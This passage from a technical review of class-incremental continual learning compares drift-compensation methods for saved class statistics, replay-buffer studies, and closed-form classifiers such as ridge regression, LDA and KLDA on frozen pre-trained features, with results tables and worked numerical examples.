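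Their own method, adversarial drift compensation, takes the 100 new images nearest to each old class's saved mean and adjusts their pixels until the old network places them near that mean. It then measures how far these altered images move between the old network and the new one. The similarity between the measured and true movement started at about 0.9 and fell to 0.7 in later phases. This works only if the new network responds to the altered images much as the old one did, which Goswami and colleagues attribute to distillation during training. The method added about 3% to the total computation but needs plenty of new images and a clear end to each phase.

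Drift can also be estimated from unlabelled test images, since they include the old classes. *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) does this while the model is in use. The resulting accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a joint model that never adapts to test images.

### Learned maps from old features to new

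A learned map can handle rotation and stretching as well as shifts. In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues, 2024), the method trains a map p after each phase to minimize the average of

‖p(f_old(x)) − f_new(x)‖²

over the new images x, where f_old and f_new are the frozen networks from before and after the phase. It then replaces each saved mean μ with p(μ). Unlike CaSSLe's predictor, this map runs from old features to new and doesn't influence the network, which has already finished training.

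In the rotation example, a linear map trained only on images A and B would be exact. The cat mean (1, 0) is the difference between their old features, so its new position must be the difference between their new features, (−1, 2) − (−1, 1) = (0, 1).

Both 2024 papers trained a ResNet-18 with LwF in ten equal phases and obtained nearly the same accuracy with uncorrected means, so their results can share a table:

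| | Saved means | SDC | Adversarial images | Learned linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 44.0 | 42.6 | 47.6 | 51.4 |

The learned map raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points, whereas SDC raised it by at most one point and lowered it on ImageNet-100. Neither paper's tables include joint-training accuracy. Other networks described earlier reached 75% to 77% on CIFAR-100 when trained jointly with labels, so a gap of roughly 30 points probably remains on that dataset.

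The map also helps self-supervised networks if some labels are available for computing class means. With CaSSLe on ImageNet-100 and labels for a quarter of the images, the map raised accuracy from 27.4% to 35.8%, while SDC lowered it slightly. The one exception among the self-supervised results was PFR on CIFAR-100 with only four labelled images per class, where the map lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 18.6%.

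A linear layer worked better than a two-layer network, by 45.4% to 43.7% on CIFAR-100 with LwF. One reason may be that a linear map sends the mean of a class exactly to the mean of its mapped features, which a nonlinear map generally doesn't. For example, the mean of −1 and 1 is 0, whose square is 0, but the mean of their squares is 1. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) saves the mean of each class's inputs to the trained encoder and passes it through the current encoder when needed. The result is up to date, but for the same reason it may differ from the true mean of the encoded images.

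### Correction during training

The methods so far correct the means once, after a phase. Toldo and Ozay (2022), in *Bring Evanescent Representations to Life in Lifelong Class Incremental Learning*, correct them after every epoch and use them to train the classifier during the phase. They combine two estimates:

- The feature-drift model learns how the new images' features have changed since the start of the phase, then applies the same change to the old class means.
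- The semantic-drift model learns at the start of the phase to predict the old class means from the new images' features. Later it makes the prediction again from the features as they are now.

(Toldo and Ozay use "semantic drift" for the change in which classes the network is learning, while Yu and colleagues use it for the movement of a class mean.) The second model assumes that old and new classes keep the same positions relative to each other. If lorries start two units to the left of buses, the model assumes they stay two units to the left, but training on buses could change their relative position.

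The method averages the two estimates and adds a further loss that penalizes disagreement between them. It then draws artificial features from a normal distribution around each corrected mean and trains the classifier on these features and the new images. Feature distillation limits the drift during training.

In the experiments, the first phase had half the classes, or 40 of them for CIFAR-100 with 20 later phases. These are final accuracies, with the gap to joint training in brackets. The uncorrected method is PASS, which also trains on artificial features but leaves the old means where they were:

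| | 5 later phases | 10 later phases | 20 later phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100 (joint 72.2)** | | | |
| PASS, saved means | 56.5 (15.7) | 47.5 (24.7) | 47.3 (24.9) |
| SDC | 57.6 (14.6) | 52.3 (20.0) | 48.8 (23.4) |
| Toldo and Ozay | 58.7 (13.5) | 56.9 (15.4) | 51.8 (20.5) |
| **Birds (joint 74.7)** | | | |
| PASS, saved means | 52.1 (22.5) | 38.0 (36.7) | 18.3 (56.4) |
| SDC | 52.3 (22.4) | 38.3 (36.4) | 18.2 (56.5) |
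| Toldo and Ozay | 57.0 (17.7) | 52.6 (22.1) | 38.3 (36.4) |

The correction helped most on the bird dataset with 20 later phases, where it more than doubled accuracy but still left a gap of 36 points. Either model alone gave much of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with ten later phases, the feature-drift model scored 53.7%, the semantic-drift model 55.4% and the two together 56.9%.

### Means and covariances in pre-trained networks

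A class also has a shape, which the covariance matrix Σ describes by recording how much its features vary in each direction and how they vary together. If a linear map A turns old features into new ones, the corrected values are

μ_new = Aμ and Σ_new = AΣAᵀ.

In the cat and dog example, multiplying the second number by 10 leaves the cats' mean at (1, 0) but raises the variance of that number from 0.25 to 25, so correcting only the mean would miss the change. With both the mean and the variance, a method can draw artificial features for every old class and retrain the head on them.

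Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, treat drift in class means and covariances separately in a pre-trained vision transformer. They shift the means after each phase with the SDC formula. For the covariances, they add a training loss that keeps distances between new images of the same class similar in the old and new networks, with each distance scaled by the class's old covariance. This loss limits drift but doesn't correct the stored covariances.

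On ImageNet-R, which has artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy after ten phases was 79.4% without the mean correction or the covariance loss, 80.8% with only the correction, 80.7% with only the loss and 81.6% with both. The 79.4% version doesn't retrain the head, so the effect of the mean correction is better judged by the 0.9-point gain from adding it to the covariance loss. Wu and colleagues report no joint-training accuracy.

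Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, correct both quantities with a learned map and do give the joint accuracy. Their experiments also show how the map can fail. These are final accuracies after ten phases for a transformer pre-trained with labels and then fine-tuned without distillation:

| | New images per phase | No correction | Linear map | Linear map with extra images |
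|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 600 | 76.6 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| Cars | 814 | 54.5 | 46.8 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 2,400 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 |

The features have 768 dimensions, so each row of the map has 768 numbers to estimate. With 600 or 814 images, the estimate was poor enough to do harm, even though Rao and colleagues pulled it toward the identity map when data were scarce. Adding unlabelled images from elsewhere solved the problem, and these didn't have to resemble the old classes closely. Even photographs of house numbers helped with the birds. A mostly linear map with a small nonlinear part also avoided the damage, reaching 74.1% on the cars without extra images. With a transformer pre-trained without labels, the linear map did no harm on any of the four datasets.

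They got their best results by combining the partly nonlinear map with extra images and feature distillation. Across four datasets and two pre-trained networks, final accuracy ranged from 0.5 points above joint training to 3.3 points below it. With distillation alone, accuracy was 1.7 to 9.0 points below joint training.

A follow-up, *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Rao, Ha and colleagues, 2026), returns to weighted averages but adds 1,024 unlabelled ImageNet photographs to the current images as reference points. The method, HopDC, draws artificial features for each old class, shifts each one according to the movement of the most similar reference images, and recomputes the mean and covariance. Averaged over the same four datasets, final accuracies were:

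| | Pre-trained with labels, no correction | Pre-trained with labels, HopDC | Pre-trained without labels, no correction | Pre-trained without labels, HopDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.6 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuning with distillation | 80.9 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 81.2 |
| Joint training | 88.1 | – | 82.2 | – |

HopDC closed 57% of the fine-tuned network's gap in one case and 81% in the other. The 2026 paper concludes that outdated class statistics are the main cause of the accuracy loss from fine-tuning. This conclusion is reasonable for these networks, which started with good pre-trained features, but it may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

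The paper also proves a limit on HopDC's error. With all features scaled to length 1, the error in the estimated movement of an old feature is at most

L × (distance to the nearest reference image + √(2τ log k)),

where L is the greatest rate at which movement changes from place to place, k is the number of reference images in the average and τ controls how strongly the average favours the closest. The first term expresses the problem that Goswami and colleagues found with SDC, since the possible error grows as the old class gets further from any available image. The guarantee is loose, however. With the paper's settings of τ = 0.05 and k = 400, the second term is 0.77 even if a reference image matches the old feature exactly, and no two features of length 1 can be more than 2 apart.

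### What correction cannot restore

Even in the collapse that sets the first number of every feature vector to zero, a linear map from old features to new ones exists, and new images would be enough to estimate it exactly. The map correctly moves both the cat mean and the dog mean to (0, 0), so the classifier can no longer tell the two classes apart.

Methods that correct the means after training leave the network unchanged, so a linear probe trained on its features scores the same before and after the correction. These methods can reduce the head's share of the joint-training gap, but they can't reduce a gap measured with probes, such as the 18.8 points in the running example. They also can't supply features that the network never learned.

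Some methods therefore combine correction with protection against collapse. *Task-recency bias strikes back* (2024) trains a small network to update old means and covariances, and adds a loss that stops the features from collapsing into fewer dimensions. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) aligns old and new features in both directions and encourages cycle consistency, meaning that a feature mapped from one space to the other and back should return to where it started. Collapse makes this impossible, so a large round-trip error could be a sign that information has been lost.

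Recomputing the class means from the old images shows the most that correction could achieve, although a real continual learner would not have those images. Gomez-Villa and colleagues did this in 2024 for the first two and three of ten phases on CIFAR-100. The true means closed a large part of the accuracy gap between the saved means and incremental joint training, and the learned map closed somewhat less. They concluded that the network had forgotten very little of the important features.

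That conclusion applies to networks trained with LwF or CaSSLe, which both protect the old features during training. Plain fine-tuning would probably leave less to recover. In the HopDC results for the network pre-trained with labels, fine-tuning without distillation was 6.4 points less accurate than fine-tuning with it, even when both were corrected for drift. High accuracy with the true means could also come from features learned in later phases, as in Hess and colleagues' exclusion test.

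## Replaying stored data

Replay stores some images from earlier phases in a buffer and mixes them into later training. Because the network sees old and new images together, replay approximates joint training, more closely as the buffer grows.

How close replay comes to joint training also depends on how the batches are drawn. If the network in the running example keeps 20 images per class, it has 26,000 new images and 1,600 stored ones in the fifth phase. If it samples uniformly from the combined set, old images make up 6% of each batch, compared with 80% under joint training. If it samples equally from every phase, the share returns to 80%, but each stored image comes up 65 times as often as each new one.

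If the buffer holds all 104,000 earlier images, the two sampling rules give the same batches and replay becomes incremental joint training. It then uses the same data as joint training from scratch but has a different training history.

Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten phases and compared continuing from the previous weights with retraining from scratch on the same new and stored images. With 20 stored images per class, continuing gave an average accuracy of 48.6% and retraining 46.2%. With 200 per class, the figures were 71.6% and 70.0%. With 400 per class, which is 80% of the data, retraining was more accurate, at 78.9% compared with 75.7%. The old weights help while they retain information about images that are no longer stored, but they reduce accuracy once most of the images are stored.

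### Three effects of replay

Replay most visibly affects the classifier head. It gives the head examples of every class, but a small buffer leaves the classes unbalanced. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, describes the resulting bias towards new classes. In Cha and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiment, the head still accounted for 20 points of the 38-point gap between plain replay and joint training.

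Replay also helps preserve old features. When an update damages features that the old classes need, the loss on the stored images rises and later updates repair some of the damage. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) strengthens this effect by saving a reference feature vector with each stored image, which reduced forgetting by 6.0 to 8.7 points compared with plain replay on four small benchmarks. However, at four bytes per number, a 512-number vector needs two thirds as much storage as an uncompressed CIFAR image.

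The third effect is to restore co-observation, since each batch again contains images from several phases.

### How large a buffer the features need

In their co-observation study, Hess and colleagues tested three buffer sizes on ImageNet-100 in four random chunks. They stored 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier chunk and sampled uniformly from the stored and new images. They label these buffers 3%, 15% and 30%, which is their share of the whole dataset by the last chunk. As a share of the earlier chunks alone, they are about 4%, 20% and 40%. Linear probes after the last chunk gave these accuracies:

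| | Labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 78.27 | 69.25 | 53.83 |
| Replay, 3% | 79.41 | 69.68 | 54.79 |
| Replay, 15% | 80.55 | 71.63 | 56.59 |
| Replay, 30% | 81.27 | 72.59 | 60.21 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 80.55 | 71.25 | 59.82 |
| Incremental joint | 82.75 | 73.50 | 62.64 |
| Joint from scratch | 83.68 | 76.42 | 69.35 |

Hess and colleagues conclude that the smallest buffer struggles to match the ensemble, which cannot forget, that a 15% buffer about matches it, and that a 30% buffer closes half the remaining distance to incremental joint training. The final results vary more than that. The 15% buffer matched the ensemble with labels and Barlow Twins but fell 3.2 points short with I-JEPA. The 30% buffer closed 33% of the remaining distance with labels, 60% with Barlow Twins and 14% with I-JEPA. The estimate of half fits better after the third chunk, when the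 30% buffer had closed 56% of the distance with both labels and Barlow Twins.

The 30% buffer closed 55% of the gap between the naive network and joint training from scratch when the networks were trained with labels, 47% with Barlow Twins and 41% with I-JEPA. The 3% buffer closed 21%, 6% and 6%, respectively.

Every run had the same number of updates per chunk, so runs with a larger buffer made fewer passes over the new images. In the runs with labels, the naive network trained on each image of the last chunk roughly 90 times, while the network with the 30% buffer trained on each about 40 times.

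Hess and colleagues take replay's lead over the ensemble as evidence that replay restores co-observation as well as preventing forgetting. This is plausible, but the lead is small. With I-JEPA it is 0.4 points, less than the standard error of the replay result. With Barlow Twins it is 1.3 points, but CaSSLe beat the ensemble by 0.8 points without storing any images, so a method can beat the ensemble without co-observation. Accuracy rises steadily with buffer size, which shows that stored images help, but not how much of the gain comes from co-observation and how much from preventing forgetting.

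### Features and the head at different buffer sizes

Replay appears to need far fewer stored images to protect a network's features than to protect its head. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks in ten phases on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and photographs of birds. They varied the replay buffer from empty to all the earlier data, and measured forgetting at the output ("shallow" forgetting) and with a linear probe ("deep" forgetting).

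A small buffer removed most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell slowly as the buffer grew, and became as low as deep forgetting only when the buffer held nearly all the data. Networks that started from pre-trained weights had almost no deep forgetting at any buffer size. The difference between the two kinds of forgetting was much smaller when each phase had its own head.

Small buffers don't always protect the features this well. In a variant with only ten features, four class-incremental phases and a 5% buffer, the network lost 52.3 points at the output and 26.2 with the probe. Ten features for 100 classes is a hard case, but it shows that how well a small buffer protects the features depends on the network.

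Lanzillotta and colleagues start their explanation from neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when a classifier keeps training after it has fitted its data. The features of all the training images in a class contract almost to a single point, the class means spread out at equal angles, and the head's weights line up with those means. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle around their common centre. In general, K class means span a subspace of K − 1 dimensions, called the active subspace.

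Without replay, an old class drops out of this arrangement. Its mean ends up with almost no component in the active subspace, like the mean of a class the network has never seen. The remaining differences between old classes lie in the other dimensions, where late in training the only influence is weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every update. Each update multiplies the old mean by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the CIFAR-100 settings of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the mean takes about 69,000 updates to halve, or between four and five phases. The spread of features around the mean does not vanish with it, so the old classes gradually become harder to tell apart.

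Replay keeps part of each old class in the active subspace. The theory treats an old class's features as a mixture in which a share π behaves like fully trained data and the rest like forgotten data, with π growing as the buffer grows. It measures separability by the squared distance between two class means divided by their total variance. In the long run,

separability is proportional to π² / (1 − π)².

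This expression is above zero for any non-empty buffer, which is the basis for the claim that even minimal replay preserves separability. But it can be tiny, falling from 1 when π is 0.5 to 0.012 when π is 0.1. The proof also assumes the mixture, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the anchoring grows faster or slower than the buffer. The theory therefore explains why a small buffer preserves some separability, but the evidence for how much comes from experiments.

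A good head is hard to learn from a few stored images because many different heads fit them equally well. In the example of two cats and two dogs, suppose the buffer holds only cat A, at (1, 0.5), and dog B, at (−1, −0.5). A head that uses the first number classifies all four animals correctly. A head that uses the second number also classifies both stored images correctly, but gets cat B and dog A wrong. Training on the buffer doesn't favor the first head, even though the features are undamaged. Neural collapse makes this worse because the stored images contract more tightly than the rest of their class, which hides the directions in which the class varies.

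To see which missing information matters, Lanzillotta and colleagues built classifiers for TinyImageNet from class means and a shared covariance matrix. Accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the covariance. It dropped further when they also took the means from the stored images, which lie too far from the centre. The classifier did worse than the network's own head when they estimated both the means and the covariance from the buffer. They suggest correcting these statistics instead of enlarging the buffer, but did not test a method for doing so.

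### Whether the two studies conflict

A small buffer seems to be enough to preserve the features in one study but not in the other. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Deep forgetting, like other forgetting scores, measures a phase's accuracy only against its earlier value. Hess and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing replay with an ensemble that also keeps everything it gained from later chunks.

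The batches also differ between the two studies. Lanzillotta and colleagues sampled equally from every phase, so old images made up 90% of each batch in the tenth phase, regardless of buffer size. In the other study, old images made up 11% of each batch in the last chunk with the smallest buffer, 37% with the middle one and 54% with the largest. Buffers that hold the same percentage of the data can therefore affect training very differently. Also, neural collapse is a theory of training with labels, so it doesn't directly cover Barlow Twins or I-JEPA.

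The two sets of results are compatible, but they don't show that 3% is always enough to prevent representation forgetting. In the random-chunk experiment, the smallest buffer recovered half of the difference between naive training and the ensemble when training used labels, but only 22% with Barlow Twins and 16% with I-JEPA. Repeating that experiment with equal sampling from every chunk would show how much of the shortfall is due to the makeup of the batches and how much to the number of stored images.

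### Replay without labels

Early attempts at replay in self-supervised learning achieved little. Fini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 in five class-incremental phases with a buffer of 500 images, or 1% of the data. They also tested dark experience replay, which additionally keeps the stored images' features close to their earlier values. (Its usual abbreviation, DER, is the same as that of the method that adds a backbone in each phase.) The brackets give the share of the naive network's gap that each method closed:

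| | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Plain replay | 50.3 (8%) | 54.6 (2%) | 54.7 (11%) |
| Dark experience replay | 50.7 (11%) | 55.3 (6%) | 54.8 (12%) |
| LUMP | 52.3 (20%) | 57.8 (21%) | 56.4 (21%) |
| Joint | 65.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 |

Fini and colleagues give two reasons why replay works less well in self-supervised training. With labels, stored images let the head retrain on old classes, but self-supervised training has neither labels nor a head. It also needs many more epochs, and the network overfits to the stored images because it sees them so often. If each update on 256 new images also replays 64 of the 500 stored ones, then over 500 epochs the network sees each stored image about 2,500 times in a single phase, five times as often as each new image. For Barlow Twins, plain replay raised the forgetting score from 0.4 to 3.0, which is consistent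 with overfitting.

There was also little forgetting to prevent on this dataset, so replay had to help mainly by letting the networks learn from old and new images together. The buffer-size experiment suggests that learning from them together requires storing far more than 1% of the data.

LUMP reduces the repetition by blending images. Madaan, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, train on

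x_mixed = λ x_new + (1 − λ) x_old,

where x_new is a current image, x_old is a random image from the buffer, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the new image and 100 in the old one becomes 170. Each stored image keeps reappearing with different partners and in different proportions, which makes it harder to memorize. The self-supervised loss itself doesn't change.

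With the SimSiam loss on CIFAR-100 in 20 phases, LUMP reached 82.3% accuracy. Naive training reached 75.4% and joint training reached 86.3%, so LUMP closed 63% of the gap. It closed 47% on TinyImageNet but only 16% on CIFAR-10, where a penalty on changing important weights did better.

These shares are mostly much larger than the 20% or so that Fini and colleagues found. One likely reason is the test Madaan and colleagues used, which classified images by their nearest neighbours and averaged the accuracy over phases of five classes each. The high scores suggest that the classifier had to choose only among the classes of one phase, so confusing classes from different phases would not lower its accuracy. *CroMo-Mixup* (2024) addresses that confusion. It trains the network to recognize a blended image's similarity to each of its two sources in proportion to that source's share of the blend,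 and it outperformed LUMP in the paper's own experiments.

In their 2026 survey, Masip and colleagues still describe overfitting to the buffer as a concern. The newer remedies they cover include altering stored images more strongly and in more varied ways, and adding noise to the old features that the network has to match.

### Plentiful storage and limited computation

Most research on replay has treated storage as the scarce resource, often limiting it to 20 images per class. Cho and colleagues argue that computation usually costs more. By their figures, a machine with eight A100 GPUs rents for over $30 an hour, while a terabyte of storage costs less than $25 a month. At 100 kilobytes per photograph, all of ImageNet-100 would take up 13 gigabytes, and storing it for a month would cost about as much as renting that machine for 40 seconds.

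They compared methods at several buffer sizes on CIFAR-100 in ten phases. FOSTER temporarily doubles the size of the network, and Weight Space Consolidation is their own method:

| Images stored per class | 20 (4%) | 80 (16%) | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| iCaRL | 50.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| BiC | 53.7 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| DER (a new backbone for each phase) | 64.0 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
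| FOSTER | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 77.7 |

FOSTER's lead over plain replay in average accuracy over the phases shrank from 17.6 points with the smallest buffer to 1.6 with the largest, although FOSTER took four to five times as long to train. *MIITA* (2026) reports that storage also matters for language models, with replay methods doing best when memory was practically unlimited and much worse when it was tightly limited.

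Cho and colleagues argue that plasticity becomes the main problem when the buffer is large. Old images dominate each batch and produce small gradients, as in the stability gap. If new images make up 20% of a batch and have a gradient of 1, and old ones have a gradient of 0.1 in the same direction, the average is only 0.28. In their experiments, accuracy on new classes fell as the buffer grew. Part of that fall may be because the head no longer favours new classes. Better evidence is that when they trained with all the old data, the loss fell faster if they reset the weights before each phase.

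Weight Space Consolidation addresses this with less compute. After a few epochs of each phase, it keeps the 20% of weights with the strongest learning signal and moves the rest halfway back to their values from the previous phase. It then averages the weights over the remaining training. With 200 images per class, the partial reset alone scored 70.8%, slightly below plain replay, while averaging alone scored 72.3% and the two together scored 73.6%. Averaging seems to matter more than the partial reset, which is meant to restore plasticity, at least at this buffer size.

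A fair comparison of methods should count everything they store. *LibContinual* does this in megabytes, including images, features and old models. A saved ResNet-18 has about 11.6 million weights and takes up roughly as much space as 15,000 uncompressed CIFAR images, or 30% of the training set. A method that saves a network after every phase may therefore need more storage than one with a large buffer.

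How much computation replay adds depends on the training schedule. Cho and colleagues found that training time grew in proportion to memory size when the number of epochs was fixed. With a fixed number of updates, replay adds little computation but leaves fewer passes over the new data. *A Good Start Matters* (2025) limits both computation and memory, allowing 600 or 1,200 updates and a buffer of 24,000 or 192,000 images from a collection of 3 million. Such experiments are the most useful for someone with a fixed training budget.

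Privacy rules can forbid keeping data even when storage is cheap. If a hospital must delete a patient's scan, it can't keep that scan in a replay buffer of any size. Replaying images from a generator, as Skierś and Deja did, avoids storing the originals, but the generator also has to learn continually and can forget.

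## Freezing a pre-trained representation

If the backbone never changes, its features can't drift and saved class statistics never go out of date. Freezing the backbone has become practical because large networks pre-trained on other data already produce features that suit many tasks. The learner passes each new image or sentence through the frozen backbone, updates some running totals, and uses a formula to compute a classifier from them. Researchers call such methods analytic because they need no gradient descent.

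### Why the number of phases stops mattering

Let X hold the features of the training images, one row per image. Y holds the labels, with a 1 in the column of each image's class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression chooses the head's weights W to minimize

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where λ sets how strongly the method prefers small weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY, so

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

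The data enter this formula only through G = XᵀX and H = XᵀY. Both are sums with one term per image, G = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and H = Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ, and a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped. Training in five phases therefore gives the same weights as training in 50. A new class adds a column to H, to which all earlier images contribute zero. The learner can delete each image after adding it to the totals.

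Here is a small example with two features, two phases and λ = 4. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix:

| | Added to G | Added to H, cat column | Added to H, dog column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: cats at (2, 0) and (1, 1) | [5, 1; 1, 1] | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Phase 2: dogs at (0, 2) and (−1, 1) | [1, −1; −1, 5] | (0, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| Total | [6, 0; 0, 6] | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

G + λI is 10 times the identity matrix, so the cat weights are (0.3, 0.1) and the dog weights are (−0.1, 0.3). These weights classify all four animals correctly. If each phase had one cat and one dog instead, with (2, 0) and (0, 2) coming first, the two phases would add [4, 0; 0, 4] and [2, 0; 0, 2] to G, and the totals would be the same.

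After phase 1, the cat weights were (0.32, 0.14). Phase 2 changed them even though it contained no cats, because each dog is a negative example for the cat class. The head therefore learns to separate old classes from new ones as well as a jointly trained ridge classifier would.

Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *ACIL*, proved that their class-incremental method gives the same result as joint ridge regression on the same features, and reported nearly identical accuracy with 5 to 50 phases. But joint training of the whole network can also improve the features, so it may still be more accurate.

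The equality also requires labels that don't depend on the phase. An audio clip can contain several sounds, and a clip from a later phase may include an old class without being labelled for it. *Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) tests a closed-form learner that fills in the missing labels for old classes with zeros. Its final mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the correct labels, was 38.4%, against 40.5% for joint training. A zero is wrong whenever the old sound is present, which probably explains part of this gap.

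### From class means to KLDA

The nearest-class-mean classifier needs even less, just a feature sum and a count for each class. It can misclassify examples because it ignores how the features vary around the means. Suppose the cat mean is (1, 0) and the dog mean is (−1, 0), and within each class the two features tend to rise and fall together. A cat at (−1, −2) is 2.8 from the cat mean and 2.0 from the dog mean, so the classifier labels it a dog.

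Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this variation into account. It assumes that every class has the same covariance matrix Σ, and gives class m the score

xᵀΣ⁻¹μₘ − ½ μₘᵀΣ⁻¹μₘ,

where μₘ is the class mean. If both features in the example have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the cat weights Σ⁻¹μ are (5/9, −4/9) and the dog weights are the opposite. The second terms are equal, so the misplaced cat scores 0.33 as a cat and −0.33 as a dog. Σ also comes from running totals. With nₘ images in class m and N in all, it equals (G − Σₘ nₘμₘμₘᵀ)/N, where Σₘ means a sum over classes.

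LDA can only draw straight boundaries between classes. Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, let the boundaries curve by first transforming the features. Their method, kernel linear discriminant analysis (KLDA), replaces each feature vector x with

z(x) = √(2/D) [cos(ω₁·x + β₁), …, cos(ω_D·x + β_D)].

The method draws each ω from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ and each β uniformly between 0 and 2π. The dot product of two transformed vectors then approximates the radial basis function kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), a standard measure of similarity. LDA runs on the transformed vectors, with D = 5,000. The random numbers stay the same in every phase, so the totals still add up as before. An ensemble version, KLDA-E, averages the predicted probabilities of five copies with different random numbers.

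Momeni and colleagues tested these classifiers on frozen features from BART-base, a language model with about 140 million parameters. CLINC, Banking and HWU contain requests to a dialogue system, and the classes are the users' intentions. DBpedia contains Wikipedia articles. Final accuracies after 7 to 10 phases were:

| | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 42.06 | 31.80 | 43.45 | 30.95 |
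| VAG, the best method that trains the model | 76.42 | 59.34 | 65.40 | 56.88 |
| Nearest class mean | 83.60 | 71.10 | 75.70 | 73.30 |
| LDA | 93.71 | 89.09 | 93.42 | 86.41 |
| KLDA | 95.90 | 92.23 | 94.13 | 87.27 |
| KLDA-E | 96.62 | 93.03 | 94.53 | 89.78 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 95.33 | 91.36 | 94.83 | 88.60 |

Even the nearest-class-mean classifier beat every method that trained the model in phases. On CLINC, adding the covariance matrix raised accuracy by 10.1 points, the kernel by 2.2 and the ensemble by 0.7. KLDA trained on CLINC in about 10 seconds, while joint fine-tuning took four minutes.

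### The claim that joint accuracy has been reached

In their 2025 survey, Momeni and Liu concluded from these experiments that continual learning can now match the accuracy of joint training and is ready for practical use. The text results support the claim about accuracy for the datasets tested. Across BART and five other language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, KLDA-E beat joint fine-tuning in 17 of 24 comparisons and was never more than a point behind.

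The evidence that KLDA-E is better than joint training is weaker. CLINC's test set has 750 sentences, so KLDA-E's 1.3-point lead there amounts to about ten sentences. KLDA-E also averages five classifiers, while the joint reference is a single model that might improve with averaging too. A single KLDA classifier on BART features was more accurate than joint fine-tuning on two datasets and less accurate on two.

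For images, Momeni and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels. With the base-size model, KLDA matched joint fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cars, but fell 1.5 points short on CIFAR-100 (88.81% against 90.30%) and 3.3 points short on TinyImageNet (83.18% against 86.43%). The survey labels these results KLDA-E, but the original paper says they come from KLDA without the ensemble. Both papers suggest that the features of vision models are not yet as good as those of language models.

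The gaps are larger when the joint reference is stronger. In *AnaCP*, Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025) fine-tuned DINOv2 jointly with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen original weights. They found this more accurate than updating all the weights. Joint accuracy rose to 93.35% on CIFAR-100 and 88.81% on TinyImageNet, while KLDA scored about the same as before, so its gaps grew to 4.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet-R, the gap was 11.0 points. For images, then, the earlier joint models were not an upper bound, and KLDA does not generally reach joint accuracy.

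### How AnaCP adapts the features

AnaCP tries to close this gap by improving the features with formulas as well. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the backbone on the first phase only, then freeze it.
2. Pass the backbone's features through a fixed random layer with 5,000 outputs.
3. Choose a target position for each class. The starting point is the class mean of the backbone's features, which the method then moves away from the other class means.
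4. Use ridge regression to map the random layer's outputs to the target of the correct class. This pulls images of the same class together.
5. Draw 100 artificial feature vectors per class from a normal distribution with the class's mean and a shared covariance. Pass them through the new mapping and fit a ridge classifier to the results.

Step 4 repeats the earlier derivation, with target positions replacing the ones and zeros in Y. Changing the targets in every phase doesn't require old images, because H depends only on each class's mean output from the random layer, number of images and current target. Step 5 is needed because the mapping changes from phase to phase, so a classifier built on its earlier outputs would be out of date.

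AnaCP moves the targets apart in three steps. It first rescales the class means by the shared covariance, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within classes. It then factors the matrix of rescaled means as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from each diagonal entry of S. For example, if two rescaled means are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the diagonal entries are 3 and 1. Raising them to 4 and 2 moves the means to (3, 1) and (1, 3), which lowers the cosine of the angle between them from 0.8 to 0.6. Finally, AnaCP undoes the rescaling.

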